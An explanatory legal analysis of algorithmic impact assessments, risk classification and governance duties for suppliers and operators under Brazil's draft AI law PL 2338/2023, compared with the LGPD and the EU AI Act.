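# Algorithmic impact assessment and governance duties in the Brazilian jurists' draft law on AI

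## The draft, the parties it binds and the systems it treats as high-risk

Brazil's Congress has been considering proposals for a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. A commission of jurists outside Congress wrote the most influential text. The president of the Federal Senate appointed the commission on 17 February 2022 to prepare a single draft, which it delivered on 6 December. The draft entered Congress in 2023 as bill PL 2338/2023. It places duties on the organisations that develop AI systems and on those that use them, and the duties grow with the risk that a system's use poses to people.

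Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the final report that contains the draft, lists the commission's 18 members and describes how they worked. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. The commission's mandate was to write a substitute for three earlier bills, from 2019, 2020 and 2021. Over four days in April and May 2022, it heard more than 50 speakers from government, universities, industry and civil society. It then held an international seminar, collected written contributions and studied how OECD countries organise the supervision of AI.

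In the statement accompanying the draft, the jurists gave the law two aims: to protect the people whom AI systems affect, and to give businesses enough legal certainty to innovate. They held that the law could pursue both without sacrificing either. They also insisted that the draft should not transplant foreign rules into a country with its own structural inequalities, racism in particular. The criteria for high risk reflect that concern by including harm to vulnerable groups and the potential for discrimination.

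The draft applies basic rules to every AI system and adds stricter ones for systems that pose more risk. Whatever the risk, people have a right to know in advance that they are dealing with AI and to ask for an explanation of its output, and the organisations responsible must maintain basic governance measures such as information security and controls against bias in data. People may also contest an output and ask for human review if it has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests. High-risk systems carry further duties, including testing, fuller documentation and an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented and repeated study of a system's risks and the measures against them. The draft bans a few uses outright as "excessive risk". These include subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger themselves, and universal scoring of citizens by the state to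 decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets access to goods, services and public policies. Police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation.

### Suppliers and operators

The draft divides duties between suppliers and operators, which Article 4 defines. A supplier (*fornecedor*) is a person or body that develops an AI system, directly or by commission, to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges for the system. An operator (*operador*) is a person or body that uses an AI system on its own behalf or for its own benefit, except for personal, non-professional use. Both definitions cover public and private bodies. The draft calls suppliers and operators collectively "AI agents" (*agentes de inteligência artificial*), a term that does not refer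 here to autonomous software. PL 2338/2023 kept these definitions, which are available in English in *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*, a translation by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados.

The draft defines "AI system" broadly, as any computational system that infers how to reach given objectives, using machine learning or logic and knowledge representation, and that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. The law can therefore cover rule-based expert systems as well as neural networks.

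A hospital that buys a tool for reading X-rays and uses it for its own benefit is an operator, whether it belongs to a city government or to private owners. The company that built the tool and sells it is the supplier. A patient who tries out a symptom checker at home is neither. Commissioning development also makes a hospital a supplier if it pays a software house to build the tool and then uses it in its own service under its own name. A hospital that buys a finished tool and retrains it on its own patients' scans is harder to classify. No article settles whether retraining counts as development, so the answer would depend on how a regulator or court read the word.

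A bank that builds its own credit model is both supplier and operator, because it develops the system for a service it provides under its own name and uses it for its own benefit. The bank therefore classifies the system, runs it and holds the documents. In the hospital's case there are at least two parties, and the buyer can ask to see the seller's assessment before signing a contract.

The definition of supplier may not cover companies that build tools only for internal use. A manufacturer that writes software to rank applicants for its own vacancies is plainly an operator. But it does not market the software and, on a narrow reading, does not use it in a service that it provides to anyone, so it may not be a supplier. This matters because only suppliers have to carry out the preliminary assessment. A regulator could treat the manufacturer as a supplier by reading "service" broadly, though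 the text does not require that reading.

### The preliminary assessment

Article 13 requires the supplier to make a preliminary assessment of every AI system, classifying its degree of risk before placing it on the market or using it in a service. The supplier must consider the criteria in the draft's chapter on risk, which contains the bans, the list of high-risk uses in Article 17 and the grounds in Article 18 on which the competent authority may extend that list. The executive would designate this authority, a federal body that would issue detailed rules, supervise and punish.

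The draft does not make entirely clear how a supplier should treat a system that Article 17 does not list but that meets one of the grounds in Article 18, such as affecting a vulnerable group. Because Article 18 concerns the authority's task of updating the list, the more natural reading is that such a system is not high-risk until the authority adds it. A careful supplier would still record why it reached that conclusion.

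If the preliminary assessment classifies the system as high-risk, an algorithmic impact assessment is mandatory, and the authority must receive both assessments. If the system is not high-risk, the supplier must document the preliminary assessment and keep the record so that it can answer for the classification later. A private supplier has no general duty to send this record to the authority or publish it.

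Article 17 sorts systems by what people use them for, so general-purpose systems, which can serve many ends, need separate treatment. Their suppliers must include in the preliminary assessment the purposes or applications indicated for the system and check them against the Article 17 list. A large language model is high-risk if its supplier offers it for screening job applicants, for example, but not merely because it can do many things. If the supplier indicates only drafting and translation, and an employer then uses the model to rank candidates, the preliminary assessment will not have covered that use. The employer is still operating a high-risk system, because the use is on the list. Yet Article 13 does not require the employer to make a new assessment, and it does not expressly require the supplier to repeat the original one when uses change.

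The authority may change the supplier's classification of a system after giving prior notice. It may also order an algorithmic impact assessment to inform an ongoing investigation, so a supplier may have to produce one before the authority has decided whether the system is high-risk. If the authority decides that it is, the impact assessment and the other governance measures for high-risk systems become mandatory. The supplier may also face penalties if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. Article 13 sets no deadline for the authority's decision or for the supplier's compliance with it.

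### High-risk uses and how the list can grow

Article 17 contains 14 entries. They fall into five broad areas.

| Area | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Education, work and access to services | Admission to schools and training, and the assessment or monitoring of students; hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocation of tasks and monitoring of workers; eligibility for essential public and private services; credit rating and assessment of a person's capacity for debt |
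| Health and emergencies | Health applications, including aids to diagnosis and medical procedures; dispatch and priority-setting for emergency services |
| Physical safety | Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity; autonomous vehicles, where their use may endanger people |
| Justice, policing and borders | Support for courts in establishing facts and applying the law; criminal investigation and public security, including predictions of offending; analysis of large datasets on crime; administrative investigations that weigh evidence or predict infractions by profiling; migration and border control |
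| Biometrics | Biometric identification systems |

The entries vary in precision. Autonomous vehicles count as high-risk only where their use could put people's physical integrity at risk. The health entry has no such condition. It covers "applications in the health area", which might include even software for booking appointments. The entry on work covers recruitment, the distribution of tasks, the evaluation of performance and access to self-employment. It would plausibly include an algorithm that assigns deliveries to self-employed couriers.

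Article 18 requires the authority to keep the list up to date by identifying new cases, each of which must meet at least one of nine criteria. Five concern possible harm: large-scale deployment, a negative effect on the exercise of rights or the use of a service, a high potential for material, moral or discriminatory damage, effects on a vulnerable group, and results that are irreversible or hard to reverse. Two others are that a similar system has already caused damage and that the system is so opaque that it is difficult to supervise. The last two concern how easily personal data identify individuals and whether those individuals could reasonably expect confidentiality.

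This threshold is low, because many systems could have some negative effect on the use of a service, and that alone would be enough. The authority is constrained mainly by procedure. Before changing the list, it must consult any regulator responsible for the sector, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. The same power covers the list of excessive-risk systems, so the authority could also add to the outright bans. Article 18 refers to identifying new cases and gives no express power to remove existing ones.

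### The supplier's classification and the checks on it

Article 22 requires an impact assessment whenever the supplier's own preliminary assessment has found the system to be high-risk. The supplier therefore has a commercial reason to classify a system too low, because doing so avoids, at least for a time, the most demanding obligation in the draft.

The draft includes several checks against this. Investigators can examine the record that Article 13 requires, and the authority can reclassify the system. Under Article 36, the authority can also impose sanctions ranging from a warning to suspension of the system. These include fines of up to R$50 million per infraction, capped for private companies at 2% of their group's turnover in Brazil. In setting a penalty, the authority must consider good faith and the consistent use of internal procedures to reduce risk, which gives suppliers some reason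 to classify honestly.

Civil liability puts further pressure on suppliers to classify their systems correctly. Under Article 27, suppliers and operators of high-risk systems are liable for the damage the systems cause, without proof of fault and in proportion to their part in it. For systems below high risk, the law would presume fault and leave the defendant to disprove it. The article refers to whether a system is high-risk, not to how the supplier classified it. A court could presumably look at the actual use, find it in Article 17 and apply the stricter rule even if the supplier had classified the system as lower-risk.

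Article 21 requires public bodies to publish the preliminary assessments of the AI systems they develop, deploy or use, whatever the degree of risk, preferably on their websites. Journalists, researchers and the people affected can then dispute a classification. The draft has no equivalent requirement for private systems. Article 7 entitles people to information about a system before they use it, including its purpose, the role of humans in its decisions and the safeguards in place, but it does not list the risk classification.

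The authority receives the files on systems that private suppliers have classified as high-risk, but the suppliers keep the files on systems they have classified lower. To find a system wrongly placed in a lower class, the authority would have to open its own inquiry or receive a complaint or a report of a serious incident. Checks on private systems therefore happen mostly after the systems are in use, and their strength depends on the resources of an authority that the draft leaves the executive to choose.

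### Where the bill stands

The Senate approved a rewritten version of PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote pending agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, July 2026) reports that the vote was put off until after the October elections. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a vote or of a new text from the Chamber's rapporteur. The digital markets bill whose passage Motta welcomed on 3 December is a separate measure (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

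## Governance, documentation and transparency duties

In their statement in the Senado Federal's report, the jurists present the governance duties as the counterpart to the rights the draft gives people affected by AI. Public bodies have additional duties. Most of the governance provisions address suppliers and operators together, without dividing the tasks between them.

### Measures for every system

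Article 19 requires suppliers and operators to set up governance structures and internal processes that can keep their systems secure and give effect to people's rights. These must include at least six measures:

- transparency about the use of AI in dealings with people, including clear and informative interfaces;
- transparency about the organisation's own governance measures;
- data management that prevents and reduces discriminatory bias;
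- compliance with data protection law, including privacy by design and techniques that minimise the use of personal data;
- suitable separation and organisation of the data for training, testing and validation;
- information security from conception to operation.

The measures apply from a system's conception until the organisation retires it. A shop that has run the same customer-service chatbot for three years must still keep it secure and tell customers they are dealing with AI.

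Part of this is already law for organisations that handle personal data. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) sets out the position of Brazil's data protection authority and matches the draft's governance measures with provisions of the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) of 2018, including its principles of transparency, security and non-discrimination. Article 19 would change more for systems that use no personal data, such as software that predicts when a water pump will fail.

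Some of the six measures are a poor fit for some of those who must follow them. A dental clinic that uses a finished scheduling tool has no training data to separate, and a rule-based system may have no training data at all. The draft requires "adequate" measures, which gives the competent authority some room to ask less of such users. Article 32 also lets the authority set different conditions for small businesses and startups, but no article exempts them.

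### What high risk adds

Article 20 requires suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to document how the system works and the decisions behind its construction, implementation and use, at every relevant stage from design to retirement. Under Article 19, the technical documentation must exist before the system goes on the market or into service and stay up to date during use. The system also needs tools that automatically record its operation, so that people can assess its accuracy, look for discrimination and check whether measures against risk are working.

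Reliability tests must cover robustness, accuracy, precision and coverage, at levels appropriate to the sector and type of application. The draft sets no minimum scores, so a supplier of diagnostic software would have to decide what rate of missed tumours is acceptable, unless the authority or a health regulator issued a standard.

The rules on bias are more detailed. Suppliers and operators must check the data for faulty labels, unrepresentative samples, missing information about affected groups, and human prejudice in how people collected and organised it. They must also take corrective measures to stop the system from absorbing and amplifying structural social biases. The team that designs and develops the system must be inclusive and seek diversity. Article 20 does not define an inclusive team or set a quota, so an inspector would struggle to prove a breach except in an extreme case.

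Suppliers and operators must adopt technical measures that make results explainable. They must also give operators and potentially affected people general information about the model's logic and criteria and, on request, enough information to interpret a particular result. In a technical note for the civil-society coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) respond to the objection that nobody can fully trace how a large neural network reaches its output. They argue that auditors can still judge whether such a system is lawful, because they can find discrimination by examining the training data or by using automated accounts to probe the system's recommendations. This is a good answer for patterns across many cases, but it helps less when someone wants to know the reason for a single decision.

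Human supervision must aim to prevent or minimise risks from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also know that people tend to trust automated results too much. They need the power to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system and stop it. Article 20 does not require them to review every output. Article 11 goes further where a decision could endanger life or physical integrity, or would be hard to reverse, by requiring people to take a significant part in the process and make the final decision.

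### Further duties for public bodies

Article 21 covers federal, state and municipal bodies that contract for, develop or use high-risk systems. Before using one, the body must hold a public consultation and a hearing, with information on the data, the system's general logic and test results, so testing must happen before the public comments.

The body must also record who used the system, in which specific case and for what purpose. If a welfare agency wrongly refused a benefit, for example, investigators could identify the official who ran the check. The data must be accurate, up to date, representative of the affected populations and tested for discriminatory bias. The system must have a programming interface that lets other systems connect to it. Citizens must have easy access to an explanation and to review by a competent official. Article 10 generally allows an alternative to human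 review where the operator can prove that this is impossible, but Article 21 does not repeat that exception for public bodies.

Besides the duty to publish preliminary assessments, Article 21 sets conditions for biometric systems. Before using one, a public body must issue rules that protect people's rights and guard against discrimination. The article also forbids processing data on race, colour or ethnicity in this context unless a law expressly allows it. The draft contains no express exception for testing, so this ban could obstruct the bias tests that the same article requires. To find out whether a face-recognition system makes more errors with Black people, testers ordinarily need to know which test subjects are Black.

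### Information for individuals, records and public disclosure

The draft's transparency duties are meant to inform the people a system affects, preserve records so that organisations can answer for their decisions, and let the public examine how organisations use AI. Trade secrecy limits each purpose differently.

Article 7 entitles affected people to information before a system is contracted or used. This includes the system's purpose, the safeguards, the consequences for the person, the identity of the operators, the categories of personal data involved and measures of reliability such as accuracy. Article 8 lets people request an explanation of a specific decision, prediction or recommendation. The explanation must cover the main factors, how much the AI system contributed to the decision, the data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight of those criteria in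 that person's case. It must also say how to contest the result. The organisation must provide an understandable explanation free of charge within 15 days, which it may extend once by another 15 if the case is complex.

Azevedo and colleagues warn that the opening words of Article 7 could exclude people who neither contract for a system nor use it, such as a person scanned by a camera in a public place or a customer whose credit profile a bank evaluates. Their proposed wording would extend the right to anyone who interacts with a system or whose personal data it processes. The risk is real but may be smaller than they suggest, because Article 7 gives the right to "affected" people without specifying who must use the system.

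The LGPD already requires organisations to explain automated decisions and gives people the right to request review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their data. The draft sets a different test for review, based on whether a decision has legal effects or a significant impact. Machado and colleagues argued that the two tests would cause legal uncertainty unless the bill made them compatible.

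Neither Article 7 nor Article 8 contains an exception for trade secrets. An organisation that wanted to hide the weight of a factor would have to argue that disclosure was not "appropriate" or rely on another law. Article 20's rule on explainability, however, expressly protects industrial and commercial secrecy. A company might therefore find it easier to refuse a request on grounds of secrecy under Article 20 than under Article 8.

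The records that organisations keep for accountability include the preliminary assessment, the technical documentation and the automatic logs. These are mainly for inspectors and courts, and the draft gives the public no general right to see them. The provisions that require the records make no exception for trade secrets. The authority has a general power to inspect, but no article expressly lets it audit a private system despite a claim of secrecy. Azevedo and colleagues proposed such a power, along with access to audit data for accredited research institutions. Under their wording, the authority could intrude on trade secrets only as far as strictly necessary and when it had a well-founded suspicion of a breach.

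The state has most of the duties to disclose information to the public. For private high-risk systems, people would rely mainly on a public database and the published conclusions of impact assessments, both subject to trade secrecy. Article 21 has no secrecy clause of its own for the information in public consultations, so an agency might have to release test results that its vendor considers confidential. Azevedo and colleagues still find the rules for public bodies too vague. They want each body to publish a fixed list of facts, including the supplier, the price, the potential risks and the energy used. If secrecy protects a purchased system, the body should still disclose the model's input and output variables and the type of algorithm.

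### Who can perform the duties: a CV-screening tool

If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview, Article 20 binds both companies because the draft lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The measures each company can take depend on what it controls.

| Duty under Article 20 | Software firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Can explain its choice of data, model and scoring method | Can explain why it bought the tool, what cut-off score it set and who acts on the ranking |
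| Automatic logs | Can build the logging function, but sees the logs only if it hosts the tool or the employer shares them | Can keep the logs and link them to interviews and job offers |
| Reliability tests | Can test the tool on sample CVs before sale | Can test it on its own vacancies and applicants |
| Control of bias | Can examine and correct the training data | Can check its job criteria and compare results across groups of applicants |
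| Inclusive team | Chooses the people who design the tool | Has no design team unless it commissions changes |
| Explainability | Can build functions that show which factors raised or lowered a score | Can explain to an applicant how it used the score |
| Human supervision | Can provide warnings and controls to override or stop the tool | Can give recruiters the training, time and authority to use those controls |

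Almost every duty needs work from both companies, but Article 20 requires those who "supply or operate" high-risk systems to adopt the whole list. Read literally, it would put the employer in breach if the software firm's design team was not inclusive. A regulator could more sensibly hold each company only to the measures within its control, but no provision states this. The rule on explainability comes closest to dividing the work, because it includes operators among those who must receive information about the model.

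The companies could divide the work by contract. The employer might demand test results, access to logs and help with explanations, while the vendor might forbid uses it had not tested. A large employer could probably insist on such terms, but a small one buying a standard subscription might have to accept whatever the vendor offered. Azevedo and colleagues would address this problem in the law by defining separate roles for those who develop, supply and apply a system.

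Machado and colleagues cite a CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018, after four years of development, because it penalised women's CVs and favoured men for technical jobs. Amazon was building the tool for its own recruitment, so it could examine both the model and the results. When one company sells such a tool to another, the developer may never learn whom the employer hired, and the employer may never see the training data. Either could miss a bias that someone with both sets of information would see.

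A rejected applicant would probably deal with the employer. Article 7 requires disclosure of the operator's identity but not the supplier's, and under Article 32 the authority considers unresolved complaints against operators. If the applicant asks which factors lowered the score, the employer has 15 days to answer, or 30 in a complex case. It may need the software firm's help, and the firm could cite the secrecy clause in Article 20, leaving the employer unable to give the full explanation it owes.

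### Enforcement and liability

Article 31 requires suppliers and operators to report serious security incidents to the authority. These include incidents that endanger life or physical integrity, interrupt critical infrastructure, seriously damage property or the environment, or seriously violate fundamental rights. The authority would set the reporting deadline and could order measures to reverse or limit the effects. A CV tool that systematically rejected Black applicants might qualify as a serious violation of rights, although "security incident" describes it awkwardly. The software firm might see the pattern across many customers before any one employer noticed it.

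Article 30 encourages suppliers and operators to write codes of good practice, alone or through associations. They may also set up governance programmes, which must include internal and external oversight and plans for reversing harm. The authority may treat voluntary adherence to a code as a sign of good faith and must take it into account when deciding on sanctions. Azevedo and colleagues object that an organisation could sign a code and change nothing. They would give credit only to organisations that prove they meet the chapter's requirements and have tried to put the code into practice. Article 36 partly addresses this concern by including the "effective implementation" of a code of ethics among its criteria for sanctions, but Article 30 still allows the authority to treat signing a code as a sign of good faith.

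Article 36 caps fines at 2% of a group's Brazilian revenue in the previous financial year, excluding taxes. If this cap applies together with the R$50 million limit, as the wording suggests, only groups with Brazilian revenue of at least R$2.5 billion could be fined the full R$50 million. A software firm whose group earned R$20 million in Brazil could then be fined at most R$400,000 per infraction.

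Suspension could cost such a firm far more. The authority may partly or wholly suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently. An order against supply could affect all the firm's Brazilian customers, while an order against one employer's use would not stop the others. The authority may also publicise the infraction, ban the processing of particular databases and bar an organisation from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology, for up to five years. It can take preventive measures before a case ends if it has evidence or a well-founded fear of harm that would be hard to repair.

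People who suffer damage can also sue. Because recruitment is high-risk, Article 27 would not require a rejected applicant to prove that either company was at fault, but each company would be liable only for its own part in the damage. Azevedo and colleagues warn that this could obstruct victims' access to justice, because it is hard to establish who contributed what in a complex chain of production.

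Under Article 28, a company is not liable if it proves that the damage was caused exclusively by the victim or a third party. An employer might blame a faulty model, and the firm that supplied the software might blame how the employer used it. The draft does not settle whether either company counts as a third party in relation to the other.

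## The algorithmic impact assessment: content, publicity and review

The draft devotes a section, Articles 22 to 26, to the algorithmic impact assessment. In the statement published with the draft in Senado Federal's report, the jurists wrote that they did this because impact assessments were prominent in existing and planned American and European regulation. They also wanted the assessment to be public, so that outsiders could scrutinise a system's risks and decisions about those risks would ultimately result from public deliberation. They wrote that one of the main aims of the whole proposal was to reduce information asymmetry, since an organisation that builds or runs a system knows far more about it than the people it affects.

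The jurists were much more specific about what an organisation must record than about what it must disclose, and they left the details of publication to later regulation. Machado and colleagues point out that the draft never defines the assessment, so its meaning has to be inferred from the steps and contents listed in Article 24.

### Who carries it out

Article 22 requires an algorithmic impact assessment when the preliminary assessment finds that a system is high-risk. Like most of the governance duties, this one falls on suppliers and operators together. They could write one assessment jointly or two separate ones, but it is unclear whether an operator could rely on its supplier's assessment.

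Article 22 sets no deadline for sending the two assessments to the authority, and the authority does not have to approve the impact assessment before the system goes into use. *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023), a report by the Brasília research centre LAPIN, proposes a stricter rule, taken from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations would have to consult a supervisory authority before using a system if a high risk remains after mitigation.

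Article 23 requires assessors to have the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence", which the draft does not define. The authority decides when outsiders must take part, so in-house staff can evidently do the work in other cases. A sensible reading is that the product's managers must not be able to dictate the findings, and that assessors should not have a personal stake in the outcome, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date.

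The authority may require outsiders to conduct or audit the assessment. Article 23 describes them as external "to the supplier", which suggests the drafters expected suppliers to conduct most assessments. Read literally, the phrase would also let an operator's employee count as an outsider, although the operator may be just as keen to use the system.

### Four steps and nine items

Article 24 sets four minimum steps: preparation, risk cognition, mitigation and monitoring. It does not explain them, but Lemos and colleagues match them to their own more detailed method. In preparation, the organisation describes the system, checks that its purpose is lawful and decides whether outside parties should take part. Risk cognition means identifying and evaluating the risks. In mitigation, the organisation chooses safeguards and considers whether the result is proportionate to the purpose and what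 risk remains (the residual risk).

Their match for monitoring is weaker. They link it to documentation and publication, but publishing a document does not replace observing the system in use. Monitoring a credit model would have to include regular checks of its errors.

The assessment must consider and record at least nine items, which fall into four groups:

- the risks known or foreseeable at the time of development, those that one can reasonably expect from the system, and the system's benefits;
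- the likelihood of adverse consequences, including how many people they could affect, and their severity, including the effort needed to mitigate them;
- the system's operating logic, and the tests, evaluations and mitigation measures used to check its effects on rights, especially discrimination;
- training and awareness of the risks, mitigation measures with a justification of the residual risk and frequent quality-control tests, and measures to inform the public about that residual risk.

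In *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) relate the second group to a common method of risk analysis, in which likelihood combines the chance of harm with the number of people exposed to it, and severity includes how hard the harm is to reverse. A rare error in a system that screens millions of people can therefore matter more than a frequent one in a small pilot.

Bioni, who was a member of the commission, and his co-authors also criticise the bill for not expressly including collective rights, such as those concerning work and the environment. The phrase "adverse consequences" is broad enough to cover job losses or pollution, but an assessor could defend ignoring them by pointing out that Article 24 does not mention them.

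Assessors must record benefits, but the draft gives no method for weighing them against risks. The nearest thing to such a method is the requirement to justify the residual risk.

When a system's effects may be irreversible or hard to reverse, a precautionary rule requires the assessment to also consider "incipient, incomplete or speculative" evidence, in the translation by Campos Thomaz Advogados. Suppose a single unconfirmed report suggested that software for ranking emergency calls underrated strokes in young patients. The assessors would have to consider the report, but the rule would not oblige them to delay the system.

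Article 24 also requires suppliers and operators to tell the authority and the people affected immediately if they learn of an unexpected risk to people's rights after a system's launch. This duty begins earlier than the Article 31 duty to report serious incidents, because it does not depend on an incident. It has no minimum level of seriousness, so a cautious company might report a great deal. A supplier may also need the operator's help to reach the people affected.

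### A worked example: a credit model

Credit rating is on the high-risk list, so a bank that builds a model to decide who gets a loan must carry out an impact assessment. Suppose the bank tests the model on two groups, each with 100,000 creditworthy applicants, and finds that the model wrongly refuses more people in group B than in group A. The bank then retrains the model, which reduces the difference.

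| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly refused before retraining | 6% (6,000 people) | 9% (9,000 people) |
| Wrongly refused after retraining | 6% (6,000 people) | 7% (7,000 people) |

The full assessment would record the original error rates, the 15,000 people wrongly refused loans and the harm to them. It would also describe the model's logic, its benefits, the retraining and the second test. The bank would need to explain how it estimated the errors, because it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

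After retraining, the model would still wrongly refuse 13,000 people, and group B's error rate would still be one percentage point higher. The bank must record and justify this residual risk. The bank might argue that a more lenient cut-off would approve too many borrowers who would default. The draft sets no acceptable level for the total number of wrongful refusals or for the gap between groups, so the authority would have no figure to judge that argument against.

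Recording the gap would not make it lawful. Article 12 separately prohibits systems that may lead to unlawful or abusive discrimination, including through disproportionate effects linked to race, gender or other personal characteristics. It allows different treatment only for demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate reasons. If the groups differed by race, for example, the assessment could be used as evidence against the bank.

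The published conclusions could be much shorter. They would have to state the model's purpose and the context, location and duration of its use. They would also have to name retraining as a mitigation measure and give the level of residual risk. Article 26 does not require a number for that level, so the bank could publish the rates of 6% and 7% or just call the remaining risk "low". It would not have to disclose the original 9%.

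Article 21 would also require a public body to stop using a system if it cannot eliminate or substantively mitigate the risks identified in the impact assessment. Because the draft does not define "substantive", a state agency using the same model to allocate subsidised loans would have to decide whether cutting the error rate from 9% to 7% qualified.

A public body must stop based on its own assessment, but no equivalent rule obliges a private bank to do so. The authority would have to act first, and could use its sanctions or preventive measures against the bank.

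### What becomes public

Article 26 makes only the conclusions of the assessment public, and only as far as trade secrets allow. They must contain at least three items:

- the system's intended purpose, context of use, and territorial and temporal scope;
- the mitigation measures and the level of risk that remains after them;
- a description of how affected groups took part, if they did.

The list omits the original risks, the test results and the severity of possible harm. A reader could learn that a company had taken measures and considered the remaining risk acceptable without learning what had gone wrong in testing. Much of the information asymmetry would remain. The authority would have the full assessment and could compare it with the published conclusions, but the draft sets out no procedure for challenging a claim of secrecy.

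The draft's requirement to publish impact assessments goes further than data protection law. Bioni and colleagues note that neither the LGPD nor the GDPR requires organisations to publish theirs. They also say that the public database of high-risk systems, which Article 43 requires the authority to create, could help people find out which systems affect them and let suppliers learn from one another's assessments.

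Article 43 would put only the "public documents" of impact assessments in the database, again subject to trade secret protection. The draft sets no deadline for publication and no standard format. Without a common format, readers might be unable to compare the residual risk of two banks' credit models, even if both banks had complied.

Security concerns may also limit what organisations are willing to disclose. *Guia para Elaboração de Relatórios de Impacto à Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (Araújo, Medeiros and Almeida, 2026), a federal guide to data protection reports, warns public bodies that a detailed account of risks and safeguards could help attackers, and suggests publishing a redacted version. Article 26 requires organisations to publish all mitigation measures except for trade secrets. A supplier could probably comply by describing its security measures in general terms, but the authority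 would need to decide how general the description could be.

### Timing, updates and public participation

Articles 22 to 26 do not expressly require the first impact assessment to come before launch. Other provisions of the draft expressly require the preliminary assessment and the technical documentation to exist before a system goes on the market or into service. A supplier could argue that the jurists would have used the same wording in Articles 22 to 26 if they had intended the same requirement.

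The better reading is that the assessment should come before launch. Article 25 calls for a continuous process throughout the system's life cycle, and Article 24 covers risks foreseeable at the time of development. The duty to report "unexpected" risks after launch also implies that someone has already identified the expected ones. Bioni and colleagues likewise treat the assessment as mainly preventive. They cite Maria Cecília Gomes, a data protection specialist who told the commission at a hearing in April 2022 that organisations should assess risks during development, before they become reality. The authority could clarify the timing, because Article 32 lets it set procedures for the assessment.

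Article 25 requires periodic updates to the assessment but leaves the interval to the authority, which must consider the system's life cycle and field of application. Until the authority sets one, an organisation would have to update its assessment but would have no deadline. Bioni and colleagues contrast this with a Californian bill that proposed annual assessments.

Reviews at a fixed interval would not be enough for systems that change often. If the authority chose a one-year interval and the bank retrained its model after two months, the published conclusions could be out of date for the next ten months. The GDPR requires a review at least when the risk changes. The draft does not expressly require this, although the words "continuous iterative process" support a similar duty.

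The rules on participation are stricter for updates than for the first assessment. Every update must include public participation through a consultation of interested parties, which may be simplified. For the first assessment, the authority may require affected groups to take part, depending on the risk and the organisation's economic size. Public bodies must hold a consultation before using a high-risk system, but if the authority does not require participation for a private system, people could first be consulted after it has been making decisions about them for months or years. This is hard to reconcile with the jurists' aim of public deliberation, since early comments are more likely to change a system's design.

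Bioni and colleagues argue that participants need preliminary documents from the assessment to make their own evaluation, but the draft does not entitle them to any. Consumer groups commenting on the bank's update might see only the published conclusions and not know that the earlier model had wrongly refused 9% of one group. The draft also does not require the bank to answer their comments.

### Comparison with the LGPD report and the EU assessment

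Brazilian law already provides for a related document, the data protection impact report. Under the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018), this report describes processing of personal data that may endanger civil liberties and fundamental rights, and the measures that reduce the risk. The controller, who makes the decisions about the processing, is responsible for the report. The LGPD also uses the word *operador*, but for someone who processes data on the controller's behalf.

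Article 27 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system professionally.

| | Jurists' draft | LGPD report | Article 27 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Suppliers and operators | The controller | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
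| On what | Every high-risk AI system, with or without personal data | Processing of personal data that may endanger liberties and rights | Most listed high-risk uses by public bodies and providers of public services; credit scoring; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| When | Throughout the life cycle; the text implies but does not state that it must begin before launch | When the data protection authority orders it; federal guidance recommends the start of planning | Before first use, with updates when relevant facts change |
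| What is public | Conclusions, subject to trade secrets | No general duty to publish; the authority may ask public bodies to do so | No general duty to publish; public authorities register a summary of the findings in an EU database |

The LGPD does not clearly say when a report is compulsory, and Araújo and colleagues noted in July 2026 that the data protection authority had not yet regulated this. In the meantime, they use a test that the authority's guidance refers to. Processing is high-risk if it meets one general criterion, such as large scale, and one specific criterion, such as decisions based solely on automated processing. Under this test, the bank in the example would probably need a report if its model refused applicants without human involvement.

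The organisation would then have to prepare two documents. Lemos and colleagues consider the algorithmic assessment broader because it also covers the algorithm, its programming and its unpredictable behaviour. Machado and colleagues expect facial recognition and health applications to require both. The draft does not specify whether one document could satisfy both laws, so organisations might have to describe the same data and safeguards twice.

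The EU assessment is narrower than the one in the European Parliament's text of June 2023, which Bioni and colleagues compared with the Brazilian bill. The Parliament's version would have applied to deployers of high-risk systems more generally. It would also have given representatives of affected people six weeks to contribute, with an exemption for small and medium-sized companies. The adopted Article 27 contains no such consultation. A European bank that uses a credit model must assess it before first use and notify the supervisory authority of the results, but it does not have to publish them.

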